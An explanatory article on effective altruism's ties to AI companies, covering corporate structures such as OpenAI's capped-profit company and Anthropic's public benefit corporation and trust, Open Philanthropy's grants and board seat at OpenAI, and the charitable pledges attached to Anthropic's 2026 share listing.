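# Effective altruism's influence on AI company governance and the debate over mission-driven boards

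## What effective altruism is, and how a company can be bound to a mission

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers and donors concerned mostly with global poverty, and part of it later turned to the risks of artificial intelligence. Effective altruists funded much of the early work on AI safety. People close to the movement sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and helped to found, fund and oversee Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and both adopted unusual legal structures meant to put a public mission ahead of profit. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive and took him back within days, which set off a public argument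 about how well those structures work and how much the movement has shaped the companies.

### The movement and its turn to AI

Seventeen people setting up an umbrella charity in Oxford chose the name "effective altruism" by vote on 3 December 2011, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019). MacAskill was one of the seventeen, and founded the Centre for Effective Altruism with his fellow philosopher Toby Ord. A second hub formed in the San Francisco Bay Area around the charity evaluator GiveWell, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group that had worried about AI before the movement had a name.

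Effective altruism's funding was concentrated from early on. MacAskill reports that by 2019 more than 3,500 people had pledged at least a tenth of their income for life, and individuals were giving over $90 million a year to GiveWell's top charities. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was distributing over $200 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, more than twice as much as all those individual donors gave.

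MacAskill defines effective altruism as working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and acting on the answer. "Good" means, as a first approximation, everyone's wellbeing counted equally. The definition doesn't require people to give any particular amount, and in a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted to leave sacrifice out of the definition. As a result, the movement has no creed to sign, which makes it hard to tell who belongs.

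Effective altruism started with malaria nets and moved into AI partly because of what it counts as evidence. Charities that hand out nets can cite randomised trials, but MacAskill insists that effective altruists never meant to rely on trials alone. He gives the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries as an example of a question that no trial could settle. Once such questions are allowed, three considerations favour working on AI.

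The first consideration is scale. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. That figure does not depend on longtermism, so someone who cares only about the present generation can still worry about AI. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority, makes the number far larger because it also includes people who would otherwise never live. The second consideration is neglect. In the early 2010s very few people worked on preventing an AI disaster, so an extra researcher might achieve more there than in a crowded field. The third is whether anyone can reduce the danger. The case has always been weakest on this point, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen. When MacAskill listed the movement's achievements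 in 2016, he cited 6.5 million children protected by nets and 360 million hens spared from cages, but gave no figure for the "significant impetus" to technical AI safety research.

The argument from scale also has critics in academic philosophy. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, David Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, believing the risks to be high makes reducing them *less* valuable. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century. It can then expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries: four if r is 20%, ninety-nine if r is 1%. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01/r centuries in expectation. That is a whole century in the safer world but only a twentieth of one in the dangerous world, where something else will probably cause extinction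 soon afterwards. One reply is that the danger may be temporary. If the risk drops sharply once humanity has learned to handle AI, surviving this century could again lead to a long future, so the value of reducing the risk now depends on how likely that drop is.

This reasoning leads those who accept it fairly directly to focus on AI companies. If a handful of developers will make the decisions that matter, a seat on one of their boards could be worth more than many research grants.

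### Members, grantees and people who share the worry

Disputes about "EA influence" often conflate three groups of people. Members identify with the movement and have taken its giving pledge, chosen a career on its advice or worked for its organisations. Grantees have taken its money, but may not share its interests. A computer scientist whose laboratory is funded by Open Philanthropy may have no interest in malaria nets or the far future. The third group fears an AI catastrophe but neither belongs to the movement nor receives anything from it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes a press report that lists Elon Musk, a former OpenAI director, among those who fear that AI could surpass human intelligence and wipe out life, though that fear alone does not make him an effective altruist.

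The groups overlap, and the boundaries between them are unclear even in the movement's own records. MacAskill lists the organisations that formally endorsed the Centre's definition separately from the people who endorsed it only on their own behalf. The second list includes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A leader's adherence therefore does not automatically extend to the institution he leads.

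Each kind of connection also needs its own kind of evidence. Grant records can show that a funder paid for research, but not that the researcher would have reached a different conclusion without the money. A director's membership in the movement shows something about his or her beliefs, but not whether they decided a given vote. A shared worry is the weakest evidence of influence, because people came to it in many different ways.

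### Why a company might take more risk than society wants

Suppose a developer can release a new model today or spend six months testing it. Releasing it today earns an extra $2 billion in profit but carries a 1% risk of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. Testing would remove that risk. The expected harm is $5 billion, so on these invented figures an early release leaves society $3 billion worse off.

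The company itself would bear perhaps only $50 billion of the $500 billion in damage, through lawsuits and lost business, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Its expected cost is therefore $0.5 billion, which leaves it an expected $1.5 billion ahead. It would choose to wait only if it expected to bear more than 40% of the damage.

Economists call the harm a company's choices impose on others a negative externality. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster (2024) gives the example of a factory that picks a cheap, dirty process over an expensive, clean one. Its owners keep all the extra profit but suffer only a small part of the pollution. He also describes the opposite case, in which a company that invents something useful cannot charge everyone who learns from it, and so does less research than society would like. Safety research whose results help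 every developer plausibly has the same problem.

Competition widens the gap. If a rival will release a similar model next month anyway, waiting costs the company its $2 billion and removes little of the danger. But delay can also hurt the public. If early users gained $4 billion more from the model than they paid for it, the early release would leave society $1 billion better off. Nobody knows the real figures, and the example is no guide to when a company should release a model. It does show why a company that counts only its own gains and losses may make the wrong decision, however careful its staff are.

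Governments normally deal with externalities by banning the activity, taxing it or subsidising an alternative. Anthropic's founders believed that AI developers did not yet face the kind of outside laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed that trust for the company. A company that binds itself to a mission is trying to supply some of the missing restraint from within.

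### What a board can do, and for whom

Most of the cases depend on the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. The basic rule, in the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve, so in practice directors hire and fire the chief executive. Fan and Nguyen write that a start-up board also handles budgets, executive pay, stock options and long-term strategy, including a sale of the company. A board can also delegate most of its management powers to a committee of directors, which is how a safety committee can get the final say on whether to release a model.

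A few people can do all this. Unless the company's documents provide otherwise, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a vote. On a board of six, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can decide.

The Delaware Code allows a company to give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Fan and Nguyen explain that investors in a start-up financed by venture capital usually take board seats to limit their risk, and that as a group they often hold most of the votes.

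Directors of an ordinary company owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the corporation and its shareholders. In *McRitchie*, a shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that directors who serve "the stockholders" must avoid harming the whole economy, because most investors own a slice of it. Laster dismissed the claim. He held that directors serve shareholders as investors in that particular company, and that founders who want a different duty can write one into the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter.

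Lawyers disagree about how freely an ordinary board may give up profit for safety when nobody can force it to. Laster quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, for the strict view that directors may consider other interests only as a means to shareholders' welfare. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that the opinion's language goes too far, and that a board may decide to avoid harming outsiders as long as its shareholders tolerate it. The difference matters less in court, because judges apply the business judgment rule, under which they rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. A board that delays a product can nearly always argue that an accident would have hurt the share price.

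Unlike members of an ordinary board, members of a mission-driven board either have a legal duty to pursue a public purpose, alongside or instead of profit, or are chosen by a body with such a purpose. There are four devices for creating such a board, and companies combine them.

### The nonprofit parent and the capped-profit company

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general usually enforces that duty. A nonprofit can control a for-profit company, which puts investors' money under directors who have no duty to maximise the return on it. On paper, this binds the company strongly to the mission, but it relies heavily on a few directors, who in many nonprofits choose their own successors and whom no outsider can vote out. OpenAI has kept a nonprofit at the top of its structure each time it has restructured.

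OpenAI was a capped-profit company from 2019 to 2025. No statute defines this form. The company limits by contract what investors can earn, and any excess goes to the nonprofit. For example, an investor who puts in $10 million under a cap of ten times the investment can receive up to $100 million, and the nonprofit receives whatever her stake would have earned beyond that. The cap removes her incentive to seek returns above $100 million, but below that amount she has the same incentives as any other investor. The cap also doesn't increase the company's share of the damage from an accident.

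### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Delaware's rules for PBCs took effect on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an online law casebook. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit. Under section 365(a), the board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter, but the statute doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

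The next subsection makes this much weaker than it seems. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. A director's balancing decision stands if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the example above, a well-briefed board would probably pass this test whether it released the model early or waited. Owning shares does not in itself create a conflict of interest in the balancing decision, so a director with a fortune in company stock may vote on the release.

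Section 367 lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Plaintiffs would therefore need $2 billion of stock in an unlisted company worth $100 billion, but only $2 million of it once the company has listed. Someone injured by an unsafe model cannot bring such a case unless she also owns enough shares.

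The Delaware Code also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company does not have to share the report with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it. The form protects directors who want to give weight to the mission, but it gives outsiders very few ways to press directors who do not.

### The purpose trust

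A purpose trust can bind the people who choose a company's directors. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can take the trustees to court for misusing its property, but a purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Delaware's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, allows such a trust even if it has no identifiable beneficiary and no charitable aim. An "enforcer", appointed under the trust's terms or by the Court of Chancery, can enforce it instead. By default, a person with a special interest in the purpose, beyond the interest everyone shares, can ask the court to appoint an enforcer, but the founders can give a single person the exclusive right to enforce the trust.

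If the trust holds voting shares, its trustees can elect directors without regard to dividends. Oregon State Bar (2025), describing businesses owned by trusts of this kind, says the attraction is that the people who make the decisions do not benefit directly when profits rise. In the earlier example, the trustees would have no share in the $2 billion. But they do not run the company, and the directors they elect and the managers under those directors may own plenty of stock. Anthropic combines this device with the previous one. It is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of shares whose only real function is to elect directors.

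### Formal power and leverage

All of these devices allocate formal power, the legal right to make a decision. They do not allocate leverage, the ability to block a decision by making it too damaging to carry out. Employees have leverage if they can leave together, because much of an AI developer's value lies in what they know. Investors have it while the company needs their next payment. The firm that supplies computing power for training and running models also has it, as do large customers who could move to a competitor.

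OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, as they did on 17 November 2023, and no rule obliged them to give way when employees objected. Three days later, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to resign and move to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman came back and the board stepped down. By 22 November, Altman was chief executive again, under a largely new board, as Fan and Nguyen recount.

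The threat of quitting can also work against profit. If researchers would quit over an unsafe release, a chief executive may find it wise to listen to them, even with no legal duty to do so.

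## How effective altruist donors funded AI safety organisations

Among effective altruist donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have funded the most AI safety work, largely on the advice of Open Philanthropy. In 2022 the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX offered the field a second fortune, but he lost it before the end of the year. A third, much larger fortune became a potential source of funding when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. That fortune consists of Anthropic stock, and safety organisations are supposed to scrutinise the company.

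### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy has made grants on AI since about 2015. It has directed more than $8 billion across all causes since 2014, according to an Associated Press story on KSL, but that total includes global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism movement itself, so it is a poor guide to its AI spending. Individual grants show more clearly what the AI money funded.

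One of the largest grants launched a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records that in January 2019 the funder recommended $55 million over five years to start the centre, usually known as CSET. CSET was to provide policy analysis for people working on national security. Open Philanthropy notes that its first head, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence community's research agency. The funder filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced AI", so its AI spending included advice to governments as well as technical research on making models safe.

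Two more grants followed, both for general support, which the centre could spend as it saw fit. One was for $8 million. The other, in August 2021, was for $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The three grants total $101.9 million. Also in August 2021, CSET announced that its funding had passed $100 million over five years, in a statement listed by EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The similar figures suggest that nearly all of the money came from one source.

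The relationship is very unequal, since the three grants come to a little over 1% of what the funder has directed since 2014 but were nearly all of the centre's income. General support gives a donor no say over a particular report, but the donor decides every few years whether to renew it, and an organisation with a single large funder has to think about that decision.

Other donors gave CSET much less. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a twelve-month grant of $275,000 in October 2024. The 2021 grant had averaged about $13 million a year, nearly fifty times as much.

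### How people moved into companies, evaluators and governments

The movement also tried to influence people's careers. The charity 80,000 Hours applies the movement's reasoning about scale and neglect to choosing a job. It has long recommended work on AI risk, including jobs at AI companies and in government. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences built largely around one-to-one meetings, where graduates can meet people who are hiring.

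Fellowships pay for people's first year or two in a new field. Open Philanthropy recommended $246,564 to Georgetown in December 2021 for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy, and $239,061 for the same purpose in 2022. The two grants total about $486,000, roughly a two-hundredth of what CSET received. Placing people costs much less than running a think tank, which helps to explain why fellowships, including some in Congress, have drawn so much attention from the movement's critics.

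Some people have moved between AI companies, research organisations and government. Paul Christiano did safety research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The center's evaluation team became METR, an independent evaluator. Jason Matheny went from the intelligence agencies to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and in 2022 became head of the RAND Corporation, a much older think tank. In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million for work on emerging technology.

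Such careers are limited evidence of the donors' influence. Matheny was a senior official before Open Philanthropy funded CSET, so the grant can't explain how he became influential, though it gave him an institution to lead and a budget for hiring. For most people who changed careers after a conference or a conversation with an adviser, nobody can say what they would have done otherwise.

Anthropic is the company with the most ties to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It adds that Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, have distanced themselves from effective altruism. The magazine Spear's, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that more than 60 current and former Anthropic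 employees have signed the movement's pledge to give away 10%.

Even if all sixty had still worked at Anthropic when it listed, they would have made up little more than 1% of its 5,300 staff. But early employees tend to hold far more stock than recent ones, so a pledge signed by someone who joined in 2021 could involve more money than hundreds signed by people who joined last year. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how much of the company's stock belongs to people in the movement.

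### FTX, and a change of name

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, had promised to give away his fortune through effective altruist channels. The FTX Future Fund, which he and his colleagues financed, opened in 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, with AI among its main interests. For a few months, safety researchers had a second large funder to apply to, and one that was eager to spend quickly. (FTX also held a stake in Anthropic.)

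When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. Organisations that had hired people or signed leases because they expected the money had to find it elsewhere or cut back. Grantees that had already received money also faced some risk, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments made before the collapse. Bankman-Fried was convicted of fraud in 2023 and later sentenced to 25 years in prison.

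The movement's reputation and budget both suffered. Dina (2026) recalls in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that Vox accused effective altruism of enabling Bankman-Fried. Cameron Meyer Shorb, head of the Wild Animal Initiative, a research funder close to the movement, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

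In the short run, FTX's collapse left Moskovitz and Tuna as the obvious funders to apply to. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It expects to grow as AI wealth reaches charities, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion on that expectation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that month that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", according to an Associated Press story on KSL.

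### The money in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's stock can reach charities through a company fund, the co-founders' pledges, employees' own gifts and the company's matching of those gifts.

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares to the fund if stockholders approved. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may choose to add another 2%. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which says this structure will let the fund pay people directly as well as give to charities. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

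Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* that the fund received 846.8 million shares. At the listing price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion. The listing price also turned out to be the baseline for the extra 2%, so the first addition becomes possible when the shares pass $124.50. In October, Anthropic had not yet said who would govern the fund, who could apply or when it would start paying out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

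The seven co-founders have made a larger promise, each pledging 80% of their equity to philanthropy. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledges at $79.4 billion, using the share price from the last private funding round. A month later, the Associated Press put them at $112 billion. Nearly all of the difference is due to the share price. The share counts that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* took from the revised prospectus add up to 1.7 billion, and 80% of those shares at $83 each comes to $113 billion.

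The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the prospectus, which does not specify when they will give or to whom. A co-founder can give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still have a vote in the Founder LLC, which controls 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The remaining 2% was worth about $400 million for each co-founder at the listing price.

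Employees have a stronger reason to follow through, because Anthropic matches their gifts. The company gives three shares for every share donated by longer-serving staff and one for every share donated by newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. A longer-serving employee who gives $1 million of stock therefore directs $4 million to charity. The company's match is in Class N shares, which carry almost no voting rights. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of employees take part.

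| Source of money | Shares | Value at $83 | What has to happen before charities are paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | Anthropic decides whom to pay, and when |
| Co-founders' pledges | 1,360 million | $113 billion | Each founder chooses to carry out a revocable promise |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion | Employees carry out their pledges, many of them only after spring 2027 |
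| Company match | over 550 million | $46 billion | Employees give first |

The figure for employees' pledges is an estimate, worked back from the press calculation below. The table covers about 3 billion shares in total, or nearly 18% of the company, based on the share count used to calculate the fund's 5%. Anthropic says the total is roughly 20%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

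### Where the figure of $156 billion comes from

After the listing, a figure of $156 billion for charity spread through the press. According to UA.News, the technology site TechCrunch calculated it using a share price of about $95, adding $80 billion in the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in employees' pledges and $53 billion in company matching. The matching figure is based on the prospectus, in which Anthropic said it had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet pledges made before 30 September.

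These figures are consistent. At $95 each, 550 million shares are worth just over $52 billion. A $53 billion match on $23 billion of gifts is a ratio of about 2.3 to one, which would result if roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock belonged to longer-serving staff. That is plausible because the company's early employees hold so much of its equity.

The total leaves out the founders' pledges, which would bring it to around $285 billion at the same price. It also depends heavily on which day's price is used. Faisal gives a pool of $144 billion, which matches the sum of TechCrunch's three items at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November. At the listing price, they come to $136 billion.

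Very little of the money has been paid out so far. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The Public Benefit Fund holds its shares, but Anthropic owns the fund, so no charity has received that stock. The clearest payment is the $50 million Anthropic donated to the city of San Francisco in November, which a company representative told TechCrunch did not come from the fund. Fortune (2026) reports that the Claude Corps, a programme from June 2026, places paid fellows in at least 400 nonprofits and gives each host $10,000 and free use of Claude. The cash grants come to at least $4 million.

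Many Anthropic employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. So even if an employee announces a $10 million gift of stock on the first possible day, charities may not have received any of it. Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic employees could have up to $60 billion in such accounts after the listing, Spear's reports. Critics say donors use the accounts more for the immediate tax benefit than for what the accounts do for charities.

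Some people who work with rich donors doubt the totals. Ben Morton Wright, who founded the consultancy Global Philanthropic, told Spear's that he was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, though he expects donors who made their money in AI to feel more urgency to give than earlier donors did.

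TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety research were likely recipients, but AI safety's share is uncertain because the movement's donors also care about malaria and animals. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes philanthropies courting AI staff for causes that most donors overlook. Charities that send cash to poor households are also preparing for donations. If a tenth of the employees' gifts and the match went to AI safety, it would still receive $6 billion or $7 billion at the listing price, more than sixty times the total of CSET's three grants.

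### Can a safety organisation depend on Anthropic's shareholders?

An evaluator that tests new models for dangerous abilities could lose funding by doing its job well, even if no donor took offence. For example, it might have a budget of $10 million, with $6 million coming from Anthropic employees who each give a fixed number of shares a year. If it found a serious fault in a Claude model, regulators might delay the release and the stock might fall by a third. The same gifts would then be worth $4 million, and the evaluator would have lost a fifth of its budget.

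Donors whose savings are in Anthropic stock could also take offence at a report that embarrasses the company, and may be slower to renew a grant to the organisation that wrote it. The organisation may soften its report in advance without anyone asking it to. The bias might also affect reports on competitors. A harsh report on OpenAI could help Anthropic's share price, so an evaluator could look fearless while being careful only about Anthropic.

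People who give to AI safety arguably do so mostly because they fear what AI might do, and many of them would be disappointed by an evaluator that went easy on Claude. That may well be true of the most committed donors. But outsiders still could not tell an honest favourable report from a timid one, and evaluators are useful only if outsiders can believe them. So little of the money has arrived that there is hardly any behaviour to judge yet.

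Having many donors protects an evaluator against pressure. If a thousand employees each give $6,000, none of them can threaten it, but a fall in the share price would still hurt its funding because they all hold the same stock. FTX's grantees faced a similar risk, and more donors would not have helped them if every donor had kept their money on the exchange. Shorb expects midsize donors to have an outsize role in funding animal advocacy, which would be better than depending on one billionaire. In AI safety, midsize donors would solve the problem only if a good part of the money came from people with no stake in an AI company.

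When someone donates Anthropic stock to a donor-advised fund, the organisation that runs the fund becomes the stock's legal owner and usually sells it, so the money no longer depends on Anthropic's share price. The donor can still recommend grants, though, and probably keeps other Anthropic shares. The founders are the extreme case, since they could give away almost everything and still help to run the company.

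Recusal, in which a person with a financial interest stays out of a decision, suits a professional grant-maker better than an individual giver. A programme officer who owns Anthropic stock can recuse himself from deciding on a grant to one of the company's critics, but a donor cannot do the same with her own gift. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told *The New York Times*. Although this removes the private gain, the money available for charity is still tied to Anthropic's value. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the shares, so outsiders cannot check whether it also funds people who assess the company.

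The Public Benefit Fund poses the problem most directly, since Anthropic would choose and pay its own examiners. Whether the fund could credibly support them depends on rules it had not published in October, above all on whether anyone outside the company will decide who gets the grants. The ban on lobbying may protect the fund from accusations of buying political influence, but it would also keep that money away from campaigns for stricter regulation of Anthropic.

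## The Open Philanthropy grant and OpenAI's board seats, 2017 to 2023

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI gave the funder a formal say in the recipient's decisions, which grants for general support normally do not. Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years, for what was then a nonprofit research laboratory less than two years old. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) published these terms that March, and Good Ventures also records them.

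Open Philanthropy thought the money itself would probably do some good, but said its main reason for the grant was the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the seat

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding safety research, and the funder responded with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a laboratory outside academia and government that employed top researchers, was advancing the field and was openly trying to build transformative AI. The term meant AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy thought only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, clearly met these criteria. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks.

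When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards that view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement between them. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for basic research, analysis of future policy problems and work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

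Open Philanthropy also disclosed some close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder's judgement that OpenAI was one of the two leading laboratories rested largely on its technical advisers' views, so some of that advice may have come from people on OpenAI's payroll. It did consult other laboratories and safety organisations too, and readers who knew of the ties could allow for them. Still, they made it hard for an outsider to treat Open Philanthropy as a detached judge of OpenAI. (Christiano has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, as the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026.)

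### How much $30 million meant to OpenAI

Tax filings show that OpenAI's nonprofit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was more than a fifth of that. The grant equaled only 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI announced in 2015, but most of that money was never paid. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and Elon Musk told them to announce the bigger number to avoid sounding hopeless, according to emails published by OpenAI (2024).

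Musk was the largest backer in 2017. He later testified that he gave about $38 million in donations and rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, while OpenAI puts his total at under $45 million. The Verge's *After I received these reassurances* gives the rate of his donations as $5 million a quarter, which would be twice Open Philanthropy's rate.

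In late 2017, while the founders argued over who would control a planned for-profit company, Musk withheld his donations, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Altman testified that OpenAI had "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, which lists Good Ventures and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, among the major donors. If Open Philanthropy's $10 million for 2018 arrived on schedule, it made up about a fifth of OpenAI's income that year.

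### One vote, a charter and a capped-profit company

A seat on OpenAI's board looked valuable partly because the founders wanted the board to have power over releases. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later made public, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. A single director could not block a release under such a rule, but Karnofsky's seat gave him one vote, access to information, and regular chances to persuade the other directors.

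In 2018 OpenAI adopted a statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and commits OpenAI to a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. In its most unusual promise, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

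This promise is hard to enforce. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI, and would work out the terms case by case. Another principle in the Charter commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the ground that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that follows both principles would keep competing until it decided that a trustworthy rival was about to build AGI first. OpenAI's more recent statement of principles omits the promise to step aside.

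Cutting-edge AI research cost far more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff, about 100 people in all, into a new partnership called OpenAI LP. The original nonprofit controlled it as general partner, the partner that runs the business. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a claim on profits but no control. According to OpenAI (2019), all of them signed agreements that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. This condition appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

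The structure also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This gave an outside director's vote more weight in those decisions. If three of the board's eight members in March 2019 had held stakes, for example, Karnofsky would have had one of five votes instead of one of eight.

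OpenAI LP was a capped-profit company. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). It could therefore earn up to $5 billion, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Without dilution by later investors, Khosla would have reached that cap when OpenAI was worth about $100 billion.

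Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license what it built and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. OpenAI did have that formal power, but it now depended on a partner that had invested more than thirty times the amount of Open Philanthropy's grant and had a commercial interest in a steady supply of products.

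### Who sat on the board

The table lists directors OpenAI publicly named, so it may omit someone who served briefly between announcements. "By March 2019" means the director was on the board when OpenAI LP launched.

| Director | Time on the board | Tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2015 to February 2018 | Not a member, though he shared the fear of an AI catastrophe |
| Sam Altman | 2015 to November 2023 | None known |
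| Greg Brockman | By March 2019, to November 2023 | None known |
| Ilya Sutskever | By March 2019, to November 2023 | None known |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2017 to 2021 | A leader of the movement, and head of the funder that made the grant |
| Adam D'Angelo | By March 2019, and still serving after November 2023 | Not known as a member, but a director of Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company |
| Tasha McCauley | By March 2019, to November 2023 | A board member of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism |
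| Reid Hoffman | By March 2019, to March 2023 | None known |
| Shivon Zilis | By March 2019, to March 2023 | None known |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 to mid-2023 | None known |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 to November 2023 | A former Open Philanthropy employee, then at a think tank it funded |

Only Karnofsky owed his seat to a grant. He stayed after the three years of funding ended, then left in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic after working at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's published terms include no right to name a successor. Some outsiders have guessed that Karnofsky recommended Toner, who joined in September 2021.

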